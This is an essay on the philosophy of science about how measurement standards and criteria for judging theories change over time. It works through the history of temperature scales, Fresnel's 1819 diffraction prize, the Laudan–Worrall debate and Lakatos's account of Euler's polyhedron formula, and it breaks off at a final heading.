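William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance. He based it on an imaginary heat engine described by Sadi Carnot, which takes in heat at a high temperature, does work without friction, and gives out heat at a low temperature. Carnot had shown that its efficiency depends only on the two temperatures. In 1848 Thomson proposed to call two degrees equal if a unit of heat "descending" through either would do the same work. By his calculations, 200° on the air thermometer was about 180° on this scale.

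Carnot's theory assumed that the engine gives out as much heat as it takes in. James Joule persuaded Thomson that some of the heat turns into work, and in 1854 Thomson replaced his definition with another:

*T*₁ / *T*₂ = *Q*₁ / *Q*₂

If an engine takes in 400 units of heat and gives out 300, the lower of its two working temperatures is therefore three quarters of the higher. On this scale the air thermometer was out by less than half a degree at 300°C. This was partly by design, since Joule had suggested a relation that would bring the scale close to the air thermometer, and Thomson called it "more convenient". So Thomson already knew which instrument the standard would favour when he chose it, which is what defenders of fixed criteria worry about.

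The definition did go on to find fault with the air thermometer, though. It implies that an "ideal" gas would make a perfect thermometer, and that such a gas would stay at the same temperature when forced through a narrow opening. Joule and Thomson tried this with real gases and used the change in temperature to calculate how far each one departed from the ideal. In a version of the correction from 1887, which the NYU slides credit to Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier, air obeys

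*pv* = (1 − φ)*RT*, where φ = 0.001173 (*p*/*p*₀)(*T*₀/*T*)³

Here *p* is the pressure of the air, *v* its volume and *R* a constant, while *p*₀ is standard pressure and *T*₀ the absolute temperature of melting ice. Calculating φ requires *T*, the quantity to be found. One can start with the uncorrected reading of the air thermometer, use it to calculate φ, correct the reading with φ, and then repeat the calculation with the corrected reading. Near the boiling point of water, an error of one degree in the starting figure changes the result by only about 0.0014 of a degree, and the next round shrinks that by the same factor. The calculation would converge like this even if the formula for φ were wrong, so a better check is whether thermometers filled with different gases, each with its own correction, give the same temperatures.

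The definition has changed again since. From 1954 it rested on the triple point of water, the temperature at which ice, liquid and vapour exist together, which was set at exactly 273.16 kelvins. Since 2019 it has rested on the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to the energy of moving particles and now has the exact value 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Physicists got that number from experiments that relied on the triple point. Now they have to measure the triple point, which they knew to about a ten-thousandth of a degree when the definition changed. Although the standard was open to revision, the international committee for thermometry set conditions for the change before physicists had the results, including that at least two fundamentally different methods measure the constant to within three parts in a million.

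### How a later standard can overrule an earlier one

Chang defines *epistemic iteration* as the creation of successive stages of knowledge, each building on the one before, to better achieve certain epistemic goals, such as precision, consistency and a wider range of application. He calls the accompanying theory of justification *progressive coherentism*. As Isaac explains it, scientists have no foundation outside their own practice, but they can use the criteria inside it to judge whether a new practice improves on the old one.

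A thermoscope that people trust because it agrees with their senses can still correct their senses. Chang requires only that the later standard agree sufficiently with the earlier one, not that it agree about everything. Suppose a woman ranks ten bowls of water by feel, which means comparing 45 pairs. A thermoscope agrees with her about 42 of them, and the other three are pairs she found hard to tell apart. When she tries those three again, she sometimes reverses her answer, while the thermoscope gives the same result each time. She has good reason to trust it about those three, and doing so doesn't undermine her evidence for trusting it, because that evidence came from the easy comparisons. If it had contradicted her about most of the 45, she would have had no reason to trust it.

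This authority extends only as far as someone has checked it. Johann Gmelin, who travelled in Siberia between 1733 and 1743, wrote that his thermometer was "not subject to the same deception as the senses", and recorded −120°F. But the mercury had frozen, which it does at about −40°F. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured mercury's freezing point with a thermocouple, which turns a difference in temperature into an electric current, and got −40.5°C (about −41°F). Six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of his figure.

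### Wedgwood's clay

At high temperatures, a thermometer's glass softens and its mercury boils. In 1782 the potter Josiah Wedgwood proposed measuring the heat of furnaces by how much a small piece of clay shrank in them. He used the expansion of silver to connect his scale to Fahrenheit's, and concluded that one of his degrees equaled 130 of Fahrenheit's. That put the melting point of copper at 4,587°F and that of cast iron at 17,977°F. The modern figures are 1,984°F and about 2,150°F.

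Wedgwood's critics lacked the modern figures but had other methods, such as measuring how much ice a hot object melted, how much a platinum bar expanded, or how long something took to cool. Each method relied on an assumption that nobody had tested at such high temperatures, for example that specific heat stays constant or that platinum expands evenly. Chang, quoted in the NYU slides, judged each method "as poorly established as Wedgwood's own" and thought their main strength was that their results agreed.

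The rival methods did not agree very well, and the slides list figures for copper ranging from 1,450 to 2,548°F. But these are all much closer to one another than to Wedgwood's, which is some evidence against his figure because the methods depend on different physical processes. If platinum expanded unevenly at high temperatures, there is no particular reason ice measurements would be wrong by the same amount. The argument would be weaker if the critics had looked for mistakes only in results that disagreed with the majority. Other people also had difficulty reproducing Wedgwood's clay pieces, so even without any rivals, his scale did poorly by the standard that Regnault later applied to mercury.

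### Whether agreement is evidence of truth

Chang does not claim that the winning methods came closer to the truth. Isaac quotes him as writing that truth, in the sense of correspondence to reality, "is beyond our reach". Isaac accepts the history but thinks Chang draws too modest a conclusion from it.

He argues partly from cases where methods with different theoretical assumptions converge. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin estimated Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, from the random jiggling of small particles in a liquid. Robert Millikan estimated it from falling oil drops and treated the same jiggling as a nuisance. They got similar values, though neither had assumed a value beforehand. Both had assumed that matter is made of particles, so their agreement was not independent proof of that.

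Isaac also argues from precision. Biologists can settle a disagreement about whether birds are dinosaurs by redrawing the category, but nobody can decide that 354 and 360.5 are the same number. The distances between numbers are fixed before anyone measures anything. Scientists can therefore make repeated measurements cluster more tightly only if what they are measuring is stable. He concludes that successful measurement reveals real fixed points in the world, and that the pattern of distances between these points describes them completely.

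The argument for real fixed points is convincing, though they may depend on conditions nobody has noticed, as the steam point depended on dust. The claim about distances is more doubtful, because Thomson defined two scales that space temperatures differently. In modern terms, his 1848 scale is the logarithm of his 1854 scale. Thermometers that agree on one also agree on the other, and a stable boiling point is stable on both. But the scales place the midpoint between freezing and boiling at different temperatures, and on the 1848 scale absolute zero is infinitely far down. Convergence and precision cannot show which spacing is real. Isaac could reply that the two scales record the same facts in different notation, but then those facts do not include a pattern of distances.

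Agreement between instruments is evidence of more than coherence, because persuasion can't change an instrument's readings the way it can change a belief. The agreement shows that something stable is there, but how that thing is described depends partly on which scale people choose.

### Philosophy and psychiatry

The philosopher Catherine Elgin thinks that philosophers improve their concepts in much the same way. In her *Iterative Explication*, the process starts from clear cases, to which a concept obviously does or does not apply. Philosophers propose a criterion that fits these cases, use it to decide some unclear ones, and revise it when it gives an answer they cannot accept. Her main example is John Locke's search for what makes someone the same person over time. Locke rejects sameness of body, because people grow and lose weight. He rejects sameness of soul, because Socrates and Cesare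 Borgia would be different people even if a soul had migrated from one to the other. He considers sameness of living organism, then settles on sameness of consciousness. It becomes clear only then that he wants the concept for assigning praise and blame, so his purpose, like one of Dewey's ends-in-view, emerged during the inquiry.

Elgin offers this as an answer to Chisholm's problem of the criterion. Chisholm assumed that criteria and judgements about cases are both fixed, so that each can be justified only by the other. If both can change, a criterion that corrects one set of judgements is tested against a different set. This removes the circularity from each step, but it does not show that the steps lead to better criteria. Regnault's glass tubes could give conflicting readings whatever he thought, but the philosophers who propose a criterion also decide which cases are clear, and people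 with the same training may share the same mistakes. Philosophy does have some checks of its own. Elgin describes a woman who at 80 remembers being 40, and at 40 remembered being 20, but at 80 remembers nothing of being 20. By Locke's criterion she is the same person at 80 as at 40, and at 40 as at 20, but not at 80 as at 20, which is impossible whatever anyone's intuitions about persons are.

The psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler has proposed epistemic iteration as a way to improve the classification of mental illness. In *An historical framework for psychiatric nosology*, Kendler (2009) argues that the present categories owe a great deal to which experts happened to be influential. The emphasis on certain kinds of hallucination in diagnosing schizophrenia, for example, came from a group in Heidelberg, reached London with a refugee from the Nazis, and entered the American diagnostic manual in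 its third edition. Robert Spitzer, who helped to draft the criteria, recalled being impressed by evidence that these symptoms could be assessed with high reliability. Reliability is close to Regnault's test and has the same limit. Psychiatrists can agree that a patient hears voices commenting on his actions, but their agreement doesn't show that everyone who hears such voices has the same illness.

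Kendler argues that the starting point will not matter in the end if each revision makes the classification perform better. As stated, this is too optimistic. A classification that scores 50 out of 100 and then gains 10 points, 5, 2.5 and so on improves every time but never gets past 70. The argument also depends on what "better" means. Emil Kraepelin classified illnesses by their course, while Eugen Bleuler looked for underlying abnormalities, and a revision might do better by one standard and worse by the other. Kendler recognizes that his proposal needs a stable consensus on such matters. He also doubts that psychiatric categories are as sharply separate as the chemical elements, which he thinks scientists would discover again if history started over.

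*AI ethics in computational psychiatry* also warns that as objective measures replace subjective ones, researchers may neglect parts of conscious experience. Physicists lost little when they stopped asking whether a bowl of water felt warm, because they wanted to know about the water. A psychiatrist who replaces a patient's account of the voices he hears with a more reliable measure may miss part of what she is trying to treat.

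## The 1819 prize for a theory of light: whether scientific method itself changes

Thermometer makers replaced their liquids and scales but kept the principle that a body has only one temperature at a time. Philosophers of science disagree about whether the general rules for judging theories are as durable as that principle. They often cite a prize that the Paris Academy of Sciences awarded in 1819 to an engineer who thought light was a wave, at a time when most leading French physicists thought it was a stream of particles.

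The competition was about diffraction, which the Académie des sciences describes as the fringes that appear where the shadow of a screen meets the light. The question, announced in 1817, required entrants to measure what happens when light passes close to one or more objects, and then to work out mathematically how the rays move as they pass. The second task suited a particle theory, in which the edge of an object pushes or pulls the passing particles off course, but entrants could still answer in terms of waves.

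Augustin Fresnel submitted his essay for the prize on 29 July 1818, according to *Fresnel and the Poisson spot*, and there was only one other entry. The judges were Biot, Laplace and Poisson, who all firmly opposed the wave theory, together with François Arago and the chemist Gay-Lussac. The American Physical Society's *July 1816* also counts Arago as a supporter of the particle theory, but this is hard to reconcile with his earlier conduct. The nineteenth-century historian William Whewell records that Arago had checked the laws in a memoir Fresnel submitted in 1815, and thought them likely "to make an epoch in science".

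Fresnel treated every point on an advancing wave as the source of a new small wave. To find how bright the light would be at any place, he added up the small waves arriving there, allowing for whether they were in step. Poisson noticed that this implied a bright spot at the centre of a round disc's shadow. Every point on the disc's edge is the same distance from the centre of the shadow, so waves passing the edge should arrive there in step. The spot would be tiny. With a disc 2 millimetres wide, a screen a metre behind it, and light from far away with a wavelength of 0.0005 millimetres, waves from the nearest and farthest points of the edge are already half a wavelength out of step an eighth of a millimetre from the centre. Poisson thought the result absurd and counted it against the theory, but Arago tried the experiment and saw the spot.

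### What impressed the judges

In a 1989 paper, the philosopher John Worrall examined the judges' reasons for giving Fresnel the prize and found that they had given the spot no special weight, although in popular versions of the story, such as Gizmodo's *Poisson's Spot*, it left them no other choice. They paid much more attention to the fringes beside the shadow of a straight edge, which people had known about since the seventeenth century.

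The old fringes were still a demanding test. For red light with a wavelength of 0.00064 millimetres from a distant source, Fresnel's theory puts the first bright fringe 0.69 millimetres outside the edge of the shadow when the screen is a metre behind the obstacle, and the second at 1.33 millimetres. At four metres both distances double. An experimenter can work out the wavelength from one fringe, but the theory then fixes the positions of all the others, and measurement could show any of those predictions to be wrong.

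Worrall, in *Publications*, a summary of his own research, holds that what matters is roughly whether the theorist used the evidence to build the theory, and that it doesn't matter in itself whether anyone already knew of the evidence. This gives defenders of fixed criteria most of what they want, because they object to tests that a candidate could not have failed. A long-known fact can be a fair test if nobody adjusted the theory to fit it.

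The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that good research programmes predict novel facts, but he changed his definition of "novel". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, he first required that nobody had observed the fact before. Later he also admitted known facts, as long as the change to the theory was not designed to explain them. Physics World reports that two scientists had noticed the bright spot a century earlier without understanding it, so it counts as novel only under Lakatos's later definition.

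The prize did not convert the judges. According to the Académie des sciences, some historians think Poisson admired the mathematics of Fresnel's theory but was not really convinced that Newton's optics should be abandoned, and supporters of the particle theory remained active for years. But the judges had announced a question that suited the particle theory and then gave the prize to a theory that three of the five disliked, so it is hard to accuse them of choosing their criteria to suit the winner.

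### A ban on hypotheses that did not last

Fresnel's waves needed something to travel in, so he supposed that space was full of an invisible ether. The strictest rules of the eighteenth century would have disqualified his theory for this. Newton had said that he did not invent hypotheses, and many natural philosophers took him to mean that science should generalize from observations and not guess at unseen causes. Georges-Louis Le Sage explained gravity by a rain of invisible particles, and David Hartley explained sensation by tiny vibrations in the nerves. Both men had to defend the use of such hypotheses as well as their own theories. By the 1840s Whewell and others had adopted a different rule, which allowed hypotheses about unseen causes if they predicted facts of a kind they had not been designed to explain.

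The philosopher Larry Laudan argued that successful theories about unseen things, including the wave theory of light, helped bring about the new rule. He thought such changes were common. Laudan (1981), in *The Philosophy of Progress*, lists several others, including drastic changes in how scientists handle experimental error and how much they value simplicity. He adds that in many periods scientists put little emphasis on surprising predictions.

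If the new rule had not yet taken hold in 1819, that would explain why the judges made so little of the bright spot. But their attitude also fits Worrall's view that surprise never mattered in itself. One report by five judges is not enough to settle which explanation is right.

In Laudan's history, the success of ether theories could support changing the rule without circularity, even though the old rule disqualified those theories. The positions of the fringes do not depend on whether there is an ether, and a physicist who followed the old rule could check them with a magnifying glass and a scale. The new rule therefore gained support from results that already counted as evidence under the old one, much as the thermoscope did in Chang's epistemic iteration.

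### Theories, methods and aims

In *Science and Values* (1984), Laudan used such cases to attack what he called the *hierarchical model* of scientific agreement. Sankey (1996), in *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism*, explains that this model has three levels. Scientists who disagree about facts or theories appeal to methodological rules. If they disagree about the rules, they ask which rule best serves their aims. But if they disagree about the aims, the model gives them no way to settle the matter by argument, because it has no higher level.

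Laudan replaced the hierarchy with a *reticulated*, or net-like, model, in which each level can provide reasons for changing the others. A method can justify a theory, but a new theory can also show that a method is unreliable, and knowledge of what methods can achieve may show that an aim is out of reach. In one of his examples, the followers of Descartes wanted science to make nature intelligible and complained that Newton's gravity acted across empty space. By the 1740s they could not show that one body pushing another was any easier to understand than gravity, and Laudan thought it was then reasonable to give up intelligibility as an aim.

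As the philosopher Karyn Freedman describes the model in *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism* (2006), one or two of the three levels stay fixed for the time being while somebody challenges another. Scientists who change a method can therefore judge the change by the aims and factual beliefs they are not revising at that moment.

Laudan was also answering Thomas Kuhn, who thought that scientists share values such as accuracy, scope and simplicity but can weigh them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one reading of Kuhn on which there is no principled way to decide between the weightings. In 1819, for example, the wave theory was much better on diffraction but could not explain polarization, a difference between beams of light that shows up when they pass through certain crystals. Two physicists could agree on this and still choose different theories.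 One who cared most about accurate fringes could choose waves, while one who wanted a single theory for all the known effects could hold out for particles. Philosophers of science also disagree about which values matter most. *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* notes that Ernst Mach put a high value on economy of thought, while inductivists prefer accuracy and Karl Popper complained that inductivists forget about content.

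In the case of light, physicists never had to agree on the weights. In 1821 Fresnel proposed that the waves vibrate from side to side as they travel, which let him explain polarization as well. As the wave theory did better on one effect after another, the choice of weights mattered less and less. Kuhn's problem remains when each rival theory still does better than the other in some respect.

### Worrall against Laudan

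In "The Value of a Fixed Methodology", his 1988 review of *Science and Values*, Worrall argued that Laudan's model collapses into relativism, because "if no principles of evaluation stay fixed, then there is no objective viewpoint" from which to show that science has progressed. We could then say only that it has progressed by the standards we happen to accept now. A community with other standards could deny that science has progressed, and neither side would be mistaken.

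Laudan answered in 1989 with "If It Ain't Broke, Don't Fix It". He pointed out that a standard may be permanent without being good. If scientists had followed the same rules since the beginning, a relativist could still ask what justified those rules, and "we have always done it this way" would be a feeble answer, since an astrologer could say the same. He argued that if we can show that some methods are better than others, we can justify our present methods even if scientists three centuries ago used different ones. Sankey notes that Laudan also denied holding that all of scientific method had changed.

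In his reply, "Fix It and Be Damned", Worrall said that nobody can give the justification Laudan demanded, because the attempt leads into the regress that Sextus Empiricus described. At some point, he said, the only honest course is to stop arguing and assert some basic principles of rationality dogmatically. If that made him a relativist by Laudan's definition, he was willing to concede the argument to relativism. Chisholm had responded to the problem in much the same way.

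Worrall's original argument has a gap. To compare two theories or two methods, people need a standard that stays fixed during the comparison, but it doesn't follow that one standard has to stay fixed through every comparison in the history of science. Dewey's critics made a similar mistake about the ends at which deliberation stops. Worrall may still be right that there are permanent principles, but he needs to find them in the history.

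### What changed when doctors discovered placebo effects

Suppose 100 patients take a new painkiller, another 100 take nothing, and a doctor records that 60 of the first group improve and 30 of the second. The drug seems to help 30 patients in every 100. Then somebody finds that people often feel better because they expect to. The doctor gives a third group dummy pills, and 50 of them improve, so the drug's advantage falls to 10. Next it turns out that doctors who know which patients took the drug tend to rate them generously. In a new trial where neither doctors nor patients know who took the drug, 55 patients improve on the drug and 50 on dummy pills.

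Laudan can say that a discovery about the world changed the method of testing drugs. Worrall can say that the underlying principle never changed, and set out the reasoning like this:

1. Before crediting a treatment with a result, rule out other plausible explanations of it.
2. Patients' and doctors' expectations can produce such results. (This is the discovery.)
3. So test the drug against a dummy, without telling patients or doctors who has which.

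The third line is new, but it follows from an old principle and a new fact. In the terms used for the library's panel, the doctors kept their criterion, that the drug itself should do some good, and improved their measure. Doctors seem to have reasoned this way long before blind trials became routine. In 1799 the English physician John Haygarth tested fashionable metal rods that were supposed to draw out pain. He used wooden copies on five patients, and when four said they felt better, he concluded that the imagination was responsible. He did not have to persuade anyone to change their view of what counts as a cure.

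Laudan could object that the principle is too vague to be a method. A doctor in 1750 who had never heard of placebo effects could follow it faithfully and run no controls, because what he finds plausible depends on what he already believes. The objection has some merit, but the principle does help to decide cases. If a surgeon opens a choking patient's blocked windpipe and the patient starts to breathe, nobody thinks the patient's expectations caused this. The principle explains why surgeons don't need a blind trial of this operation, whereas the rule "always run a blind trial" would require one.

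Blind trials have not given doctors a fixed standard of comparison either. *The Elastic Ruler* points out that placebo responses vary between groups of people and seem to be growing over time. If 53 patients on placebo improve instead of 50, a drug that still helps 55 loses more than half its measured advantage, though the drug itself is the same.

The placebo case therefore supports Worrall about the criterion and Laudan about the measure. The change in the rule about hypotheses is harder for Worrall to explain this way. He could say that scientists always wanted well-tested theories and later discovered that theories about unseen things can be well tested. But many defenders of the old rule wanted certainty, which tests could not give them, because a false theory can make true predictions. A strict Newtonian could have accepted every measurement of the fringes and still refused to believe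 in the ether. Whewell would have had to persuade him to settle for less than certainty, and so to change his aim.

### How Laudan justifies a method

In later papers Laudan tried to justify methods without appealing to anything permanent, an approach he called *normative naturalism*. He argued that a methodological rule is shorthand for a claim about means and ends. Popper's advice to avoid *ad hoc* hypotheses, those made up to save a theory from an awkward result, becomes "if you want very risky theories, avoid *ad hoc* hypotheses". Researchers can then test the rule by finding out whether people who follow it get what they want.

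Suppose 40 drugs pass open trials and 15 later prove useless, while 40 pass blind trials and only 4 later prove useless. If the aim is to find drugs that work, blind trials look better. But somebody has to establish which drugs were useless, presumably with more trials, and a critic can ask what justifies the method used in those trials. Laudan tried to stop this regress with one general principle. If a method has consistently promoted an aim in the past and its rivals have not, we should expect it to be more likely than its rivals to promote that aim in future. He thought that followers of every major theory of method already accept this principle, and that if it is unsound, no general rule is sound.

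Sankey thinks this is enough. A determined sceptic can question the principle too, but Sankey sees no reason why scientists should have to give more justification than they ever use in their own work. He adds that the principle is open to revision, since it depends on whether past experience is a good guide.

It is hard to see how anyone could make that revision. Someone who gave up the principle because it had often failed would be using its past record to predict its future performance, and so would still be relying on it. Laudan has in effect supplied a small version of the permanent core that Worrall asked for, though they still disagree about how much it contains. Worrall wants fixed principles for judging theories, while Laudan's principle gives no reason to prefer any theory, or even any method, until somebody looks at the record.

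### Who judges the aims

Laudan's principle can show that a method serves an aim, but not that the aim is worth having. To judge the aims themselves, Laudan added that they should be consistent with one another and that scientists should drop any that are *utopian*. An aim is utopian if scientists have good reason to think it impossible, cannot say clearly what it is, or cannot tell when they have achieved it. Laudan thought truth was utopian in the third way, since we could not recognize a true theory if we had one. Meno had raised much the same problem about virtue when he asked Socrates how he would recognize it.

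Cíntora (1999), in *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims*, objects that people can sensibly pursue a goal they will never reach if they can get closer to it. A perfectly accurate thermometer is presumably impossible, but Regnault was not wasting his time trying to build one. Laudan could reply that Regnault could tell when two thermometers agreed more closely, whereas nobody can tell when one theory is closer to the truth than another. The distinction is fair, but it changes the test from whether scientists can achieve an aim to whether they can detect progress towards it.

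Cíntora also argues that the tests let in too much. Someone might propose that science aim to find theories that agree with a literal reading of the Torah. That aim is clear enough, and achievable. Laudan excludes it by also requiring that any new aim allow most of the acknowledged great achievements of science to still count as science. To identify those achievements, he relies on success in prediction and control. Cíntora replies that Laudan must justify those standards as well.

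Several critics thought Laudan had exempted his own rules from the revision he recommended for everyone else's. Gerald Doppelt raised the problem of relativism for the model in 1986. Freedman lists him among those who complained that the ban on unrealizable aims is a value judgement, not an empirical finding. Harvey Siegel argued that observation may establish that an aim is utopian, but not that people ought to give up utopian aims.

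Freedman defends Laudan against this complaint. Researchers can study which standards scientists actually use to criticize aims. If they find that scientists regularly reject unrealizable aims, a naturalist can adopt the ban on that basis. But the ban is then a feature of present-day science and could change like any other. She concludes that naturalists like Laudan have to accept a form of relativism. She doesn't think this makes scientific choices irrational, because scientists can still give reasons for them within the standards of their time.

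### Changing everything a piece at a time

Holding some standards fixed while revising others preserves continuity at each step, but not necessarily over a long series of steps. In a simplified history, physicists begin with a particle theory of light, a rule against hypotheses and the aim of certainty. They first keep the rule and the aim, but accept that waves at least describe the fringes better. Next they keep the wave theory and the aim, but relax the rule because hypotheses have proved so useful. Finally they keep the theory and the new rule, but give up the aim of certainty because no hypothesis can be certain. Two of the three stay the same at each step, but by the end all three have changed. Elgin's woman of 80, who remembers being 40 but not being 20, is similar.

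A physicist from the beginning of this history might say that his successors had changed their standards without improving them. They could answer by comparing his physics directly with theirs on something he already cared about, accurate prediction. Fresnel could predict where the fringes would fall to within a fraction of a millimetre, and the particle theorists could not. The earlier physicist could check this by measuring the fringes himself. He might still want certainty, and his successors could not prove him wrong to want it, but they could point out that nobody had achieved it.

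## Euler's formula for polyhedra: definitions revised by counterexamples

Mathematicians have sometimes had to decide what words such as "polyhedron" or "function" covered after they thought they had finished a proof. Mathematics is otherwise a very strong example for those who defend fixed criteria, because people test a mathematical claim by trying to prove it and seem to agree about what a proof is.

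Imre Lakatos, who wanted scientific research programmes to predict novel facts, had earlier studied a case of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he became known for opposing formalism in the philosophy of mathematics, by which he meant identifying mathematics with formal systems of symbols and rules. His *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963) presents more than a century of argument about Euler's formula as a conversation between a teacher and pupils, with the real history in the footnotes.

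The formula came from Leonhard Euler, who in 1750 was trying to classify polyhedra, solids with flat faces such as cubes and pyramids. Anyone can classify polygons by their number of sides, but the number of faces does not do the same for solids. Euler therefore counted the corners (vertices) and edges as well. He noticed that if a solid has V vertices, E edges and F faces, then

V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. For a square pyramid, the sum is 5 − 8 + 5 = 2. Euler tried other solids, found that the formula held, and admitted that he could not yet prove it rigorously.

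In 1811 Augustin-Louis Cauchy offered a proof, which is easiest to follow on a cube.

1. Imagine that the cube is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. There is now one face fewer, so the total is 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw a diagonal across each of the five remaining faces. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same: 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time, working inwards from the boundary. Each removal takes away either a face and an edge, or a face, two edges and a vertex. Neither changes the total.
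4. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Count the missing face again, and the total for the cube is 2.

Nothing here seems to depend on the solid being a cube. In 1890 the French mathematician Ernest de Jonquières still insisted that Cauchy had proved the formula for all polyhedra.

### Solids that break the formula

By then mathematicians had known for decades about solids that do not fit.

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
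|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubical hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Small stellated dodecahedron | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 |

Simon Lhuilier described the hollow cube in 1812–13. He got the idea from a friend's mineral collection, where some crystals contained other crystals. The picture frame is made of four pieces of wood joined diagonally at the corners, and the joints count as edges. The small stellated dodecahedron, which Kepler called the urchin, is a spiky solid whose faces are twelve five-pointed stars that pass through one another.

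The totals depend on what one counts. If the frame's maker sands the front and back until the joints disappear, each becomes a single ring-shaped face. The total is then 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, so the frame satisfies Euler's formula even though it still has a hole.

### Four ways of answering a counterexample

One pupil in Lakatos's dialogue argues that the formula is false and the class should abandon it, because it is supposed to hold for all polyhedra and fails for the hollow cube, which is a polyhedron. The logic is sound, but anyone who stops there never learns why the formula works for so many solids.

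Another pupil, Delta, calls the hollow cube a monster, not a polyhedron, and Lakatos calls this response *monster-barring*. Delta takes most of his definitions from real mathematicians. In 1794 Adrien-Marie Legendre had defined a polyhedron as a solid bounded by plane faces, which includes the hollow cube. Jonquières excluded it by requiring that a point be able to travel over the whole surface without a break. Two tetrahedra joined along an edge meet that requirement, but their total is 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. August Möbius excluded them in 1865 by requiring exactly two faces to meet at every edge. Jonquières excluded the frame by requiring that every point in space lie on at least one plane that cuts the solid in a single polygon. Every plane through a point in the frame's hole cuts the frame in two separate places.

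In 1860 Richard Baltzer suggested finding another name for solids that break Euler's formula, because he did not consider them genuine polyhedra. If mathematicians had defined polyhedra as solids that satisfy the formula, no counterexample could have existed. But they could have learned nothing about any solid from the formula, because they would have had to count a solid's vertices, edges and faces to find out whether it was a polyhedron.

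A more cautious pupil accepts the counterexamples and lists them as exceptions. Lakatos, in *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, distinguishes two ways of doing this. One is to exclude each kind of exception as it appears, which gives no assurance that the list is complete. Lhuilier's editor thought his list was complete, but it left out the joined tetrahedra, which Johann Hessel found twenty years later. The other is to restrict the theorem to a class of solids that looks safe, usually the convex ones, which have no dents or holes. The restricted theorem is true, but it leaves out some solids that satisfy the formula. For example, a cube with a pyramid-shaped dent in one face is not convex, but its total is still 9 − 16 + 9 = 2.

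The teacher prefers to go back to the proof and find the step that fails. If you cut one face out of a rubber picture frame, you cannot stretch the rest flat, so Cauchy's first step does not work. The teacher calls a solid *simple* if the first step does work for it, and restricts the formula to simple polyhedra. Then a pupil puts a small cube in the middle of the top of a larger one. This solid is simple, yet its total is 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The second step fails because the top of the large cube is now a ring around the base of the small one, and a line from the ring's inner boundary to its outer boundary adds an edge without dividing the ring into two faces. The teacher therefore also requires every face to be *simply connected*, which here means that a cut from one point on its boundary to another always divides it in two.

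### How the proof showed what was missing

Both the monster-barrer and the teacher respond to a counterexample by changing their position so that the counterexample no longer refutes it. A defender of fixed criteria can reasonably ask how they differ. Lakatos raises the same difficulty with a cylinder, which has three faces, two circular edges and no vertices, so its total is 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. Someone could exclude it by adding the condition that a polyhedron has at least 17 edges. But that would also exclude the cube, and Cauchy's proof doesn't depend on the number of edges. The condition that faces be simply connected is different because the second step of the proof fails without it, as anyone can check by trying to draw the diagonal.

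The conditions that came from the proof also led to a more general result. Take a long square bar whose surface is divided by five square outlines, one at each end and three in between. It has 20 vertices, 36 edges and 18 faces, and 20 − 36 + 18 = 2. Now bend it round and glue the ends together to make the picture frame. The two end faces disappear. Their eight vertices merge into four and their eight edges into four, so the frame has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces. The lost vertices and edges cancel out, and the total falls by 2 because two faces have gone. Each further hole lowers it by 2 again. For a closed surface in one piece, with two distinct sides (an *orientable* surface), *g* holes and faces that are all discs, the rule is

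V − E + F = 2 − 2*g*

With no holes this is Euler's formula, and with one hole it gives the frame's 0. A frame with two windows should give −2. Gluing two frames together along an outer face of each makes a solid with 28 vertices, 60 edges and 30 faces, and 28 − 60 + 30 = −2. Jonquières's definition only excludes such a solid from the polyhedra.

The other solids fit as well. The hollow cube has two separate surfaces, each with a total of 2. The urchin's total of −6 is the value for *g* = 4, and its twelve faces do form a surface of that kind if we treat each star as a pentagon twisted to cross itself. The urchin has no holes you could put a finger through, so "hole" now has a more abstract meaning.

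Lakatos's catalogue makes the other methods look less useful than they were. Lhuilier listed his exceptions and worked out how much each kind changes the total: a cavity adds 2, a tunnel subtracts 2, and an inner boundary in a face adds 1. His rule gives the right answer for the sanded frame, which has one tunnel and two ring-shaped faces, so its total is 2 − 2 + 2 = 2. Möbius required that two faces meet at every edge in order to exclude the joined tetrahedra, and this requirement is now part of what mathematicians mean by a closed surface. A definition proposed to save a theorem can turn out to be a good one, but to find out we have to see what it explains besides the case that prompted it.

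### What the mathematicians settled along the way

In 1750 mathematicians could not have said whether a picture frame was a counterexample to Euler's formula, because they had not decided whether it was a polyhedron. They decided this during the work, mostly after they had counted its edges. They also decided what counts as a face during the work. Louis Poinsot wrote in 1809 that the urchin, a star-shaped polyhedron, breaks the formula, and in 1858 that the formula holds for all star-shaped polyhedra. He had not miscounted either time, but by 1858 he apparently saw each visible triangle as a face. Counted that way, the urchin has 32 vertices, 90 edges and 60 faces, and 32 − 90 + 60 = 2, as the formula requires.

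When the cylinder appears, one pupil says that "stretched flat" had always meant "stretched flat in one piece", and that he had merely left this unsaid. Another accuses him of rewriting history. The first pupil claims to be articulating a standard he already held, which is hard to believe of the real mathematicians. Euler stated his formula for all polyhedra, and Cauchy seems to have been unable to imagine one that was not roughly a distorted sphere. They had no settled view about frames to articulate. The mathematicians who later excluded frames, or included them, were choosing among possible ways to make the vague word "polyhedron" precise, and neither choice contradicted an earlier decision.

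Which way is best depends on the purpose, and the purpose changed too. Euler wanted to classify solids. By the end of the nineteenth century, many mathematicians cared about polyhedra mainly as a means of studying surfaces, and for them a ring-shaped face was a nuisance they could remove by drawing an extra line. A mineralogist describing a crystal shaped like a small cube on a large one has no reason to add that line.

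### Whether the standard of proof changed as well

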